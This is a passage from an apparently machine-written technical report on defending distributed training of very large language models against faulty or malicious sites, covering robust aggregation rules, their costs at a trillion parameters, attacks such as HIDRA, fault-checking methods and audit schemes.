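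FLTrust may also work poorly when honest updates are nearly perpendicular, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, because honest sites would then get scores close to zero. Suppose three honest sites each score 0.05, and a Byzantine site that has learned the reference update sends one that scores 0.1. The Byzantine site would have 40% of the total weight. Only a tenth of its update's length would have to point along the reference, so the site could choose the rest almost freely. The tests on small classifiers don't show whether this would happen in a language model.

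**Testing the loss.** Another approach is to measure how an update changes the loss. Zeno, the synchronous predecessor of Zeno++, scores each update by how much it would lower the loss on a small trusted sample, minus a penalty for the update's length. It discards the lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest, so it needs only one honest participant, not a majority. More simply, an operator could apply the combined update and restore the old weights if the loss on held-out text rises.

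Testing each update separately reveals more than testing the combined one. If one of four sites sends −g while the others send g, the average is still g/2, which lowers the loss and passes the simpler test. Zeno would give −g a low score. Both tests can miss a small slowdown in training, because the measured loss varies with the choice of examples. They can also miss damage to a skill that the held-out text doesn't cover, such as a rare programming language, and may undervalue an honest site that trains on that skill.

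Backdoors are FLTrust's main weakness, as they are for Zeno++, because the trusted examples don't contain the trigger. FLTrust withstood a backdoor attack in which malicious participants greatly enlarged their updates, probably because it rescales updates. But an attacker who spreads a backdoor over many rounds doesn't need enlarged updates.

### Giving every site the same kind of data

Giving every site a random sample of the same data helps most when there are few sites. Under Allouah and colleagues' convergence theorem, an error of up to 4κG² can remain, where G measures the differences between honest sites' data. With κ at its lower limit, this is 2G² for four sites and G²/2 for ten. Random sampling brings G close to zero, so having only four sites matters much less.

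Random sampling also makes it easier to build a representative root dataset, because one sample can stand for every site's data. However, it spreads any poisoned documents across all the sites. If the poisoned documents were all at one site, its update might stand out from the other three. After shuffling, all four updates carry the same bias, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

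## What robust aggregation costs at a trillion parameters

A robust rule needs each update separately, and in the running example each one is 2 terabytes. The overhead depends mainly on how many updates the rule compares. With four sites, the extra traffic and computation are small. With a thousand replicas, the arithmetic still takes little compute, but memory and the links between sites become the limit.

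### How the rules divide over many machines

No accelerator can hold a whole update, so engineers divide the weights into shards and assign one to each machine, which processes that shard of every update. The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately, so each machine can finish its shard alone.

Krum compares whole updates by squared distance, which is a sum over all the weights, so each machine can compute the part from its own shard and the machines can then add up the parts. With n updates, each shard contributes n(n − 1)/2 numbers, one for each pair, however large the model is. That is six numbers for four sites and about 500,000, or 2 megabytes, for 1,000 replicas. The geometric median and centered clipping need only n distances per pass.

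Spectral rules find the direction in which the updates vary most and remove updates that lie far out along it. The standard versions start from a covariance matrix, which records how every pair of weights varies together. For a trillion weights, the matrix would have 10²⁴ entries, far too many to store.

In the table, n is the number of updates, f is the number that may be false, and d is the number of weights. The arithmetic for spectral filtering comes from *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023). The other entries follow from the rules' definitions.

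| Rule | Arithmetic | Numbers in memory | Extra numbers exchanged per shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | nd | d, for a running total | None |
| Median, trimmed mean | nd log n | nd, or far fewer if processed in pieces | None |
| Geometric median, centered clipping | About 3nd per pass | nd | n per pass |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | About 1.5n²d | nd | n(n − 1)/2 |
| Spectral filtering with a covariance matrix | Up to fd³ | d² | Parts of a d × d matrix |

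### Four sites

A ring all-reduce hides individual updates, but the four sites can avoid this without sending more data if each site combines all four updates for a quarter of the weights. Each site then sends 1.5 terabytes of its own update, followed by 1.5 terabytes of combined results.

| Exchange | Sent by each site | Time at 1 Tb/s | Rules it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce | 3 TB | 24 seconds | Plain average, and rules built from sums |
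| Separate updates, one quarter per site | 3 TB | 24 seconds | All that divide over shards |
| Every full update to every site | 6 TB | 48 seconds | All |
| Central server with one 1 Tb/s link | 2 TB, and 8 TB back from the server | At least 64 seconds | All |

These figures assume every pair of sites can exchange data directly. If the fiber physically forms a ring, data for the opposite site crosses two links, which adds a third to the traffic of the quarter-per-site exchange. Authentication tags and headers add less than 1% in every case.

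Under the quarter-per-site exchange, a Byzantine site can do more harm if the sites aggregate with a Krum variant than if they use the median. A false median damages only that site's quarter of the weights. With Krum, the site can report false distances for its quarter that make its own update look close to another one and the honest updates look far apart. The other sites would then select its update for the whole model. Sending every full update to every site prevents this, because each site computes all the distances itself. It takes 24 seconds longer, about 0.5% of an 83-minute DiLoCo round.

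Robust aggregation takes little computation. With a trillion weights, calculating the six pairwise distances between the four updates takes about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations. Storing all four updates in full would take only 320 megabytes on each of a site's 25,000 accelerators.

Waiting for gradients can add more time than aggregating them in conventional data parallelism, where replicas send the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of earlier layers. The median of each layer can be computed as soon as all four versions of its gradients arrive. Krum needs the distances between updates over the whole model before it can select one, so the second half of the exchange, which takes 12 seconds, can't start until the last gradient arrives.

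An operator could avoid this delay by running Krum on each layer separately. A rule that is (f, κ)-robust on every layer is also (f, κ)-robust on the whole model, because squared errors and squared distances both add up across layers. Other guarantees no longer hold when the rule is applied layer by layer.

### A thousand replicas

Suppose the operator instead compares 1,000 replicas, with 250 at each site and 100 accelerators per replica. Krum then computes distances for 499,500 pairs of updates. Each distance takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition per weight, so Krum needs about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A training step on 16 million tokens takes about six operations per weight per token, or about 10²⁰ in total. Krum therefore adds about 1.5% to the arithmetic in each step, whereas recomputing every update would double it.

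Memory is a bigger problem. A thousand separate updates take up 2 petabytes, or 20 gigabytes on each of the 100,000 accelerators. A plain average avoids this because a machine can add each incoming value to a running total and discard it. The median and the trimmed mean can work through the model in small pieces and reuse the same memory. Krum has to compute all the distances between updates before it can select one, so the machines must either keep all 2 petabytes or send the updates twice.

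Sending updates separately also increases the load on the links between sites, which normally carry only one combined update per site. If the aggregation rule requires all 1,000 updates, each site has to send three-quarters of the data in its 250 updates, or 375 terabytes. At 1 terabit per second, that takes 50 minutes instead of 24 seconds.

Inside a building, replicas can exchange separate updates with the same total traffic as a ring, but the data has to cross the whole network instead of passing between neighbors, and switches that add updates along the way no longer help. The practical arrangement is therefore the two-level trimmed mean, which sends only the four site results over the long-haul links and brings that traffic back to 3 terabytes per site.

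### Rules that still allow summing

Some rules need only sums, so they can run over a ring. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing*, describe one such rule, BRACE, in which participants vote on the direction of each weight:

1. Each participant replaces every value in its gradient with its sign, +1 or −1.
2. The participants add up the signs around the ring.
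3. Whoever holds a finished total turns it into +1 if it exceeds a threshold, and into −1 otherwise.
4. The participants pass the results around the ring.

Fang and colleagues tested BRACE with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the plain ring's error rate rose from 24% to 89% when malicious participants sent random noise, while BRACE's stayed at 24%. A backdoor worked on 89% of marked images with the plain ring and on 2% with BRACE. In a test on clothing images, BRACE withstood up to 40% malicious participants but failed at 45%.

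Votes also take little bandwidth. With four sites, the total has only five possible values from −4 to 4, so it fits in 3 bits, and the result fits in one. The exchange would take 3 seconds instead of 24. But the votes discard the size of each gradient value. The threshold also favors −1, because every tie counts as −1. If the three honest sites vote two to one for +1, a Byzantine site can vote −1 to create a tie and reverse the result.

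Fang and colleagues assume that participants add up the votes correctly and cheat only in their own gradients. Without that assumption, the last site to add to a total could replace it with any value.

**Finding a median by counting.** *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) finds the median through a series of sums. Participants receive a trial value for each weight and answer 1 if their own value is at or below it, and 0 otherwise. If more than half answer 1, the median is at or below the trial value. Each trial halves the remaining range, so ten trials narrow it by a factor of about 1,000.

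With four sites, this would be slower than exchanging the updates. Each count needs 3 bits, so ten questions would take 45 seconds over a ring and give only an approximate median. With 1,000 replicas, a count needs 10 bits, and each site can add up its replicas' answers before sending them. Ten questions would then take 150 seconds between sites, compared with 50 minutes to send the updates separately.

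Anyone who adds up the counts can falsify them. To prevent this, Giskard splits each answer into coded shares and gives them to a small committee of participants, who check and add the answers without learning them. Committees pass their totals up a tree, and the top committee adds random noise for privacy before revealing the count.

Touat and colleagues calculate that, with 10% of participants Byzantine, this protection requires the busiest participant to send and receive 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 terabytes in a network of one million. The figures come from a model based on their code, and they describe them as the traffic for a scalar median, meaning the median for a single weight. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the method is impractical for a trillion weights.

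Giskard also requires fewer than a quarter of participants to be Byzantine, so it does not cover the case where one site out of four is Byzantine. It is designed for participants who want to hide their updates from each other, which sites owned by one company usually don't need to do.

### HIDRA: attacking the shortcut

Spectral rules avoid the factor of √d that can weaken the median and the trimmed mean in large models, because their guarantee depends only on the honest updates' spread in the noisiest direction.

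The covariance matrix makes this protection hard to provide. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that one processor core needs about 150 seconds to find the noisiest direction for just 10,000 weights. Programmers therefore split the updates into chunks of about 1,000 weights and filter each one separately.

Choudhary and colleagues' attack, HIDRA, exploits these chunks. The filter stops removing updates once the largest variance in a chunk falls below a threshold, which has to be well above the honest variance so that honest updates survive. In each chunk, the attacker does the following:

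1. It estimates the mean of the honest updates.
2. It places all its false updates at one point, in the direction that pulls the average toward zero or past it.
3. It moves that point as far out as it can without pushing the variance over the threshold.

The filter then removes nothing. Suppose a fifth of the updates are false and the threshold is 4.5 times the honest variance, a setting that earlier software used. The false updates can be almost five standard deviations from the honest mean, which shifts the chunk's average by nearly one standard deviation. Equal shifts in c chunks produce a total error √c times the error in one chunk. A trillion weights make a billion chunks, so the total error would be about 32,000 times as large.

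The HIDRA attack cut the accuracy of several models from over 80% to below 10% when it corrupted a fifth of the updates. Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy by less than 5% against the same defenses.

A run with few updates doesn't need chunks. All the variation among n updates lies in at most n − 1 directions, and software can find the noisiest direction from an n × n table of inner products. Computing the table takes about n²d operations, a figure that Choudhary and colleagues also give for approximate methods. For 1,000 replicas that is 10¹⁸, slightly less than Krum needs, and the shards again exchange only about 500,000 numbers each. The filter can run its later rounds on the same table.

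Spectral filtering also helps less when there are few updates. If three of four sites are honest, their updates vary in only two directions, and the noisier direction accounts for at least half of the total variance. An error guarantee based on the variance in that direction can therefore be at most √2 times as tight as one with the same constant based on the total variance. The median and the trimmed mean already have guarantees based on the total variance, so four sites would gain little from a spectral rule.

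### The quasi-linear aggregator

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, designed a spectral rule, RandEigen, that avoids both the chunks and the fixed threshold:

1. It multiplies every update by the same random matrix. This shrinks each one to a short vector and roughly preserves the distances between them.
2. It finds the noisiest direction among the short vectors.
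3. It removes updates at random, with a higher probability the farther they lie from the mean in that direction.
4. It repeats the search and removal until the largest variance stops changing or it reaches a limit on removals, then averages the full versions of the remaining updates.

RandEigen's computation is quasi-linear, so apart from logarithmic factors it grows in proportion to nd, the number of participants times the number of parameters. In a test on a classifier of handwritten digits, where 20 of 100 participants were malicious and used the HIDRA attack, accuracy was 93.4% with RandEigen and 9.8% with chunked filtering.

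At a trillion weights, however, the logarithmic factor is large. With Lee and colleagues' settings, each short vector has about 2,800 numbers, so shrinking 1,000 updates takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, five times as many as the table of inner products needs. RandEigen needs less arithmetic than the table only with more than about 5,500 updates, and for four sites it would need roughly a thousand times as much.

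The proof also assumes that at most one participant in 12 is malicious. With 83 malicious participants out of 1,000, it limits the average error to about 117 times the honest standard deviation in the noisiest direction. The trimmed mean's proven limit is about 25 in the same units, because 917 honest updates vary in at most 916 directions. RandEigen may do better in practice, but the trimmed mean is simpler and has the tighter proven limit at this number of participants.

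### Combining compression with robustness

Compression reduces traffic but can make honest updates differ more from one another. Suppose each participant sends a random tenth of its gradient values, multiplied by ten to keep the average correct. This adds noise that is typically three times as long as the gradient. If participants choose their tenths independently, most of the values for any given weight are zero, so the median is zero too.

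In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) have all participants send gradients for the same random selection of weights, so honest participants with identical gradients still send identical messages. The server keeps a running average of each participant's messages and applies a robust rule to these averages. If everyone derives the selection from a shared random seed, nobody has to send it.

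Each participant stores two vectors of the model's size, compared with four in the best earlier method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE. The method saves traffic but not server memory, because the server still stores 2(n + 1)d numbers for n participants and d parameters. At 2 bytes each, a trillion-parameter model needs 20 terabytes for four sites and 4 petabytes for 1,000 replicas.

In the four-site example, sending a tenth of the values would shorten the 24-second exchange to 2.4 seconds. But the maximum learning rate allowed by Gupta and colleagues' proof also falls by a factor of ten, so the proof doesn't guarantee less traffic over a whole run. They report large savings over Byz-DASHA-PAGE in practice, but their tests used image classifiers.

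### Measured overheads and the largest tests

AggregaThor, a 2019 system by Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, added robust rules to TensorFlow, Google's training framework, in an early attempt to measure their overhead in working software. Its developers reported overheads of 19% for a weaker form of protection and 43% for a stronger one. Those figures are for a setup in which a central server receives every gradient, so they don't apply to a run that divides the work among thousands of accelerators.

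Lee and colleagues give newer timings, measured on an NVIDIA V100, a GPU from 2017.

| Model and participants | Plain average | RandEigen | Chunked filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, about 262,000 parameters, 100 participants | Under 0.01 seconds | 2.1–2.8 seconds | 32–42 seconds |
| BERT, about 134 million parameters, 20 participants | 0.01 seconds | 1.6–1.8 seconds | 35–38 seconds |

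These timings are a poor basis for predicting how long aggregation would take for larger models. The BERT test involved about 100 times as many values as the classifier test, yet RandEigen took less time on it. Two of the timings for chunked filtering are identical to the hundredth of a second in both tests, although its running time should grow with the size of the model.

BERT, an early language model, is the largest model in the experiments described here for which a robust rule combined updates to all the weights. The model in the running example has about 7,500 times as many parameters, and the BERT test ran for only 20 fine-tuning steps.

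In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a defense on larger models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2. The smallest Llama-3.2 model has about one billion parameters. Their defense uses a neural network to compare participants' updates and give suspicious ones less weight. On two text classification datasets, it improved accuracy by 1.21% over existing defenses.

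However, the participants used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. At a rank of 8, the thin matrices for a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix contain 32,768 numbers, while the full matrix contains 4.2 million. Li and colleagues therefore tested their defense on updates much smaller than the models.

The same reduction means that robust aggregation takes little transfer time or storage for fine-tuning. If the trainable matrices for a one-trillion-parameter model had 1% as many numbers as the model, an update would be 20 gigabytes. The four sites could exchange these updates separately in a quarter of a second, and 1,000 updates would occupy only 20 terabytes.

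## Checking updates by recomputation and by comparing replicas

Robust aggregation compares updates that honest sites compute from different data, so a false update can go unnoticed among them. With recomputation, two machines start from the same weights, process the same text and run the same program, so their gradients should match, and a mismatch means at least one is wrong. Recomputing every update would double the work, so practical methods check only part of it or look for signs of an error that take less computation to detect.

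### Comparing weights that should be identical

In conventional data parallelism, all copies of the weights should be identical bit for bit. To check this, each replica can compute a hash of its weights and send it to the others. In the running example, each replica is spread over 100 accelerators, with 20 gigabytes of weights on each. Reading them takes about 10 milliseconds at 2 terabytes per second, and a hash is only 32 bytes, so the sites could run this check at every ten-second step with little overhead.

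Comparing replicas shows whether they have diverged, for example because someone changed a finished average on its way to one site. With four sites, if one replica differs from the other three, it is probably the wrong one.

Comparing replicas misses any error that all copies share, such as a corrupted gradient that has already entered the average. Altenbernd and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal to compare checksums of weights and optimizer state. A malicious site can also pass the check easily, because it knows the correct weights and can send their hash even if it computes with different ones.

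In a DiLoCo run, the sites can compare weights only just after an exchange, because their copies legitimately differ between exchanges. With sharded data parallelism, there may be nothing to compare, because the replicas in a sharded group together hold only one copy of the weights.

### Replaying a suspicious step

An operator can catch an error before it reaches the average by repeating a computation and comparing the results. This requires deterministic training, in which the same weights, data and random seeds always give the same output. In 2023, Google was already using deterministic replay to isolate wrong computations and scanners to test idle machines, according to *Gemini*, HackerNoon's repost of Google's first Gemini report. Google's June 2025 report, *Gemini 2.5*, describes synchronous training on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers, and lists the handling of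 silent data corruption among the main advances in its training software.

How to interpret a repeated step depends on where the operator runs it. If the same machine produces a different result the second time, it probably has an intermittent fault. If it reproduces its result but another machine does not, the first machine may have a permanent fault. If both machines produce the same result, the cause is more likely to be the data or the code. The rerun mechanism in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, follows this logic.

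A replay has to resemble the original computation closely. Zheng and colleagues replay the exact training workload and input data that triggered a failure, and report that their system dealt with 40 incidents at ByteDance. Lei and colleagues report that general diagnostic tests find only about 70% of faulty GPUs and take more than eight hours to identify one. Even an exact replay can miss an intermittent fault. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong.

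To avoid replaying every step, the software needs a signal that takes little compute and shows which steps to repeat. Altenbernd and colleagues use the size of the change that AdamW is about to make to the weights. Their detector flags a step if this size jumps much more than usual, and is more sensitive if the gradient's norm jumps too. The software then recomputes the step before continuing. They trained three models for 10,000 steps and injected faults, each lasting up to five steps, into about one step in 100.

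| Model | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million parameters | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Detection slowed training by at most about 1%. However, the runs used a single GPU and the most harmful kinds of faults, and Altenbernd and colleagues switched the faults off during the recomputation, whereas a real faulty chip might make the same mistake again.

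The detector is also less effective against small errors. Xia and colleagues tested it with faults at almost every step. When each fault corrupted ten values, perplexity rose by 2.5 in one model and 3.2 in the other, compared with 4.0 and 5.4 without protection. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, it rose by about 1.2, because the larger errors were easier to detect. The detector also took up 11% to 12% of the running time in their implementation, far more than Altenbernd and colleagues measured.

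Xia and colleagues' own method, TrainSDC, always computes queries and keys twice, because errors there do lasting harm but barely show in the output. It compares the two results using two short XOR fingerprints of each, one of which mixes in each value's position so that errors in different places are less likely to cancel out. For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC compares how much each GPU's values grow across a layer with the median of the other GPUs, and replays the step if one GPU stands out. In a calibration test on two models, this comparison with the median caught 35% and 15% of faults with ten wrong values, and 85% and 67% of faults with 100,000.

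On six GPUs, the comparison raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. If each of 1,000 replicas raised false alarms independently at that rate, nearly half of all steps would have at least one false alarm. The operator would have to replay only the suspected replica's work, but the other replicas might still have to wait for the replay.

### Checks built into matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, which has a property that makes it cheap to check. Suppose a chip multiplies A by B:

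A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. There is a shorter way to get these sums. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by that column gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the chip had returned 54 instead of 50, the second row of its product would add up to 97, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

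The same check on the columns would be off by 4 in the second column. Together the two checks locate the wrong entry and give its correct value. Huang and Abraham introduced this method, algorithm-based fault tolerance, in 1984. For two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, the row check adds only about 0.05% to the arithmetic, though rereading the values also takes time. Two errors in the same row can cancel out, so a more careful check multiplies the entries by random numbers before adding them.

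*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains that rounding makes the two ways of computing a sum disagree slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. In bfloat16, rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. When Lei and colleagues flipped one bit in an input matrix, the error was indistinguishable from rounding error. But many accelerators add up products in a more precise 32-bit format and round only the final result. When Lei and colleagues took the checksum before that rounding, each injected error stood out clearly.

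Their system, AEGIS, treats a checksum mismatch only as a reason to look closer:

1. It compares the mismatch with a threshold that adapts to recent training. The threshold doubles after an alarm and falls again after a quiet period.
2. If the mismatch is too large, it saves the affected row of the result and the inputs needed to recompute it.
3. It repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for another pipeline stage.
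4. It reports a fault only if the repeated result differs from the original in at least one bit.

To save memory, many training runs discard the results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. AEGIS also uses this recomputation as a check, by keeping a fingerprint of the first result and comparing it with the second. This covers operations such as normalization, where matrix checksums don't work. During the deployment at ByteDance, other methods found only one fault that AEGIS had missed, although the true number of missed faults is unknown.

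Integer arithmetic involves no rounding, so checking it requires no threshold. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a check that finds the row, column and exact size of an error, so the software can correct the result immediately. This check does not carry over directly to training, which still relies mainly on floating-point numbers.

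Arithmetic checks address faults rather than attacks, because a malicious site can still change its update afterward.

### Giving the same work to several participants

Catching a malicious participant requires someone else to do the same work. With planned redundancy, a central server splits each batch into parts and assigns each part to several participants. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) compares three such schemes.

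DRACO gives each part to at least 2f + 1 participants, so that honest answers outnumber false ones. The server then recovers exactly the gradient it would have had without an attack. With one Byzantine site out of four, three sites would have to process every example, so the run would get only 1.33 sites' worth of data. The trimmed mean keeps about 3.4 sites' worth, but it does not guarantee an exact result.

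Two copies are enough to detect a disagreement, and the server could ask for a third only when they differ. Such a run would normally get two sites' worth of data. Two Byzantine participants that hold the same part could still submit the same false answer.

DETOX uses fewer copies than DRACO. It takes a majority vote within small groups and then applies a robust aggregation rule to the winners. Its guarantee holds only if Byzantine participants are scattered at random and make up less than one in 40. An attacker who controls two members of a group of three decides that group's vote. If an operator formed the groups within sites, an attacker who took over one site would control every group there.

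Konstantinidis and colleagues designed Aspis to detect such collusion. With seven participants and three copies of each part, it splits the batch into 35 parts and gives each part to a different set of three participants. Every participant processes 15 parts, and any two have five parts in common. An honest participant can disagree only with the Byzantine ones, of which there are at most f, so the server flags any participant that disagrees with more than f others.

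Suppose two of the seven participants are Byzantine. They can outvote the honest third participant on each of the five parts they share. If they falsified all five, each of them would disagree with five honest participants, and the server flags anyone who disagrees with three. They can therefore falsify only two of the 35 parts without being flagged.

Aspis needs a large batch because it splits the work into many parts. A variant, Aspis+, needs only seven parts for seven participants and reshuffles who gets which parts at every step. Against weaker attackers, Aspis+ identified all the Byzantine participants within about five steps. Konstantinidis and colleagues tested image classifiers. Both schemes assume a trusted server that holds all the data. With three copies of the work, they also triple the computation, which would be hard to justify for a frontier model.

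Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, give each participant several overlapping parts of the data. Each participant sends the server a single weighted sum of the gradients computed on those parts. Because the data overlap, the honest participants' sums are closer together than their gradients would be without the overlap, so a false sum can do less to shift the result of a robust rule such as the median. Li and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks as the overlap grows. The server recovers only an approximate gradient, but it doesn't have to identify which participants sent false sums. An operator can therefore choose how much extra computation to use, whereas DRACO doesn't work below a minimum amount.

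### Random audits

Auditing a random sample takes much less computation than assigning all the work twice. If an auditor chooses each update independently with probability p and recomputes it, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share of updates audited | 10 false updates | 100 false updates | 300 false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
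| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Auditing a random 1% of updates adds about 1% to the computation. This works against slow sabotage and backdoors spread over many updates, but a single false update has a 99% chance of going unchecked. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling for pipelines because some attacks ruin training within a few steps, before an audit is likely to catch them. Audits therefore need to be combined with a defense that limits the damage from each update.

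Gorbunov and colleagues combined audits with centered clipping. Their protocol has no trusted server, and assumes that every participant can read all the training data and that fewer than half are Byzantine. One step works as follows:

1. A public random seed determines which examples each participant must use.
2. Each participant computes its gradient, splits it into slices, and publishes a signed hash of every slice. From then on, it can't change its gradient unnoticed.
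3. Each participant collects one slice from everybody, combines the copies by centered clipping, and returns the result.
4. The participants jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control. It selects the auditors and the participants they will check.
5. Each auditor recomputes the gradient of its target instead of computing one of its own for the next step.
6. If the hashes don't match, the auditor publishes an accusation. All participants then recompute the disputed gradient, and ban the target if it cheated or the auditor if the accusation was false.

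Participants must publish their hashes before they learn who will be audited. Otherwise, those not selected could cheat without risking an audit.

A dishonest participant could also return a wrong result in step 3. To check this without collecting all the gradients, the participants first publish hashes of the combined slices and then draw a random direction. Each participant calculates how far the clipped difference between its own slice and the result points in that direction, and publishes this one number. If the result is correct, the numbers add up to zero. The extra messages don't grow with the size of the model. Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on an image classifier and on pre-training ALBERT-large, a small language model, with almost half of the participants malicious.

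### Why rounding forces a tolerance

Comparing hashes works only if honest machines produce exactly the same bits. Floating-point addition doesn't guarantee this, because the result depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the next number the format can represent is 258. Adding 1 twice leaves 256 unchanged, but adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. Different chips, software versions and group sizes add numbers in different orders, so an honest auditor can get a slightly different gradient.

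The auditor then has to accept any gradient within some distance of its own, so an attacker can make small changes that pass the audit. If the tolerance is 1% of the gradient's length, an attacker who adds an error of that size in the same direction at every step shifts the sum of the gradients by one gradient's length after 100 steps.

The simplest way to avoid a tolerance is to give the auditor the same chips and software as the site it checks, with settings that fix the order of every operation. A company that owns all its sites can do this. But a malicious package or a design flaw in the chips would then produce the same wrong answer at both sites.

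Reproducible arithmetic lets different machines produce exactly the same result. Verde, a verification system that Arun and colleagues at Gensyn published in 2025, comes with a library of operations that perform additions in the same order on every type of chip. These operations are slower, because the fastest routines for each chip add in whatever order suits its circuits. Developers also have to write a reproducible version of each operation the model uses.

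When honest providers' results match exactly, disputes take little computation to settle. In Verde, two or more providers run the same training program. If their results differ, a referee compares their intermediate hashes, repeatedly halving the disputed range until it finds the first step that differs. This takes nine comparisons for 500 steps. The referee then finds the first operation that differs within that step and recomputes only that operation. At least one provider has to be honest, because if they all give the same false answer, there is no dispute to trigger a check.

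### SENTINEL: monitoring pipeline stages

SENTINEL, Dolatabadi and colleagues' system for pipelines, checks workers' messages without recomputing them. It places trusted programs, called verifiers, between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it, and measures how far each worker's values lie from that average in four ways, including the share of values with the opposite sign. SENTINEL bans a worker after five suspicious messages, or immediately if one is more than 100 times over the threshold. Every 100 clean steps removes one earlier violation from a worker's record. When a verifier catches a bad message, it warns the verifiers further along so that they don't flag honest workers for passing on the damage.

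The table adds SENTINEL's results to the earlier ones for the model with 600 million parameters, whose loss without an attack was 3.82.

| Attack | Malicious workers caught | Average steps until the ban | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as activations | 100% | 6.5 | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 13 | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Random gradients | 100% | 1 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
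| Gradient noise modeled on "A Little Is Enough" | 79% | 211 | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Gradients with every sign flipped | 0% | – | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Detection was weaker in larger models. With four billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious workers, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. With 1.2 billion parameters, more than 60% of the workers it flagged during an attack that used old activations were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues also report that they combined SENTINEL with SWARM, a system for training over the internet, and trained on 128 machines in different places.

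SENTINEL's theorem has the same limitation as an audit with a tolerance, because a worker that stays below the threshold can shift the final model by an amount proportional to that threshold. The tests covered attacks that disrupt training, but not backdoors. SENTINEL also needs 1,000 steps with only honest workers to establish a baseline, and an honest majority at every stage. If each of four sites held one stage of the pipeline, a Byzantine site would control all the copies of its stage, and the verifier would compare the site's false values with earlier values from the same site.

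### One site auditing another

In conventional data parallelism, all sites hold the same weights, so a site that audits another needs only the examples, the random seeds and the exact software version the other site used. If a batch has 16 million tokens and the run has 1,000 replicas, each replica processes 16,000 tokens, which take up about 64 kilobytes. That is negligible next to a 2-terabyte update. Sites that aren't allowed to share their data can't use this method.

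The auditor should read the examples from its own copy of the data, in an order the sites agreed on beforehand. If the audited site could choose the examples, it could compute a correct gradient from poisoned text and pass the audit.

Each site sends only the average of its 250 replicas' gradients, so an auditor who recomputes just a few of them has nothing to compare them with. A random direction, as used in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, could solve this. The site first publishes a hash of each replica's gradient. After the sites have drawn a random direction, it publishes each gradient's component in that direction, one number per replica. The average of the 250 numbers must match the component of the site's update in that direction, apart from rounding. If the site has altered the average, at least one of the numbers must be false, and an auditor who recomputes that replica's gradient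 will notice. Auditing 1% of the work would occupy ten of the run's 1,000 replicas at each step.

**Auditing a pseudo-gradient.** A DiLoCo update is harder to check because it comes from 500 local steps. To repeat the whole round, the auditor needs the starting weights, all the examples in order, and the site's AdamW averages from the end of the previous round. Repeating it would take a site of the same size another 83 minutes. Tiny rounding differences grow from step to step, as small hardware errors did in Ma and colleagues' tests. After 500 steps, an honest auditor's result could be so far from the original that any tolerance wide enough to accept it would also accept harmful updates. Repeating a whole round is therefore useful only if the arithmetic is exactly reproducible.

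The auditor can instead check short stretches of training. The site saves its full training state every 50 steps and publishes a hash of each saved state before anyone knows which stretch the auditor will choose. The auditor loads the state at the start of that stretch, repeats the 50 steps, and compares the result with the next saved state. With the weights and both AdamW averages at 4 bytes per value, one state is 12 terabytes, which takes 96 seconds to send at 1 terabit per second. Storing ten states per round takes 120 terabytes at each site. If the arithmetic is not reproducible, the site can instead save the state before and after a single step, so that rounding differences have little time to grow.

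The sites also have to check that the pseudo-gradient a site sent matches its last saved state. Otherwise a site could train honestly for 500 steps and then send something else. Each receiver can check this without repeating any training, by subtracting the pseudo-gradient from the shared starting weights and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the last saved state. If the site compresses its update, it also has to publish a hash of the compressed version, and the auditor has to repeat the compression.

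Auditing takes longer to expose a Byzantine site in a DiLoCo run because sites send far fewer updates. If the site falsifies one stretch in every round and the auditor repeats 1% of all stretches, catching it takes 100 rounds on average, or almost six days. By then the false updates are part of the shared weights. The operator would have to recompute the site's earlier work to find the first false update, which is possible only if it kept the saved states and hashes from those rounds.
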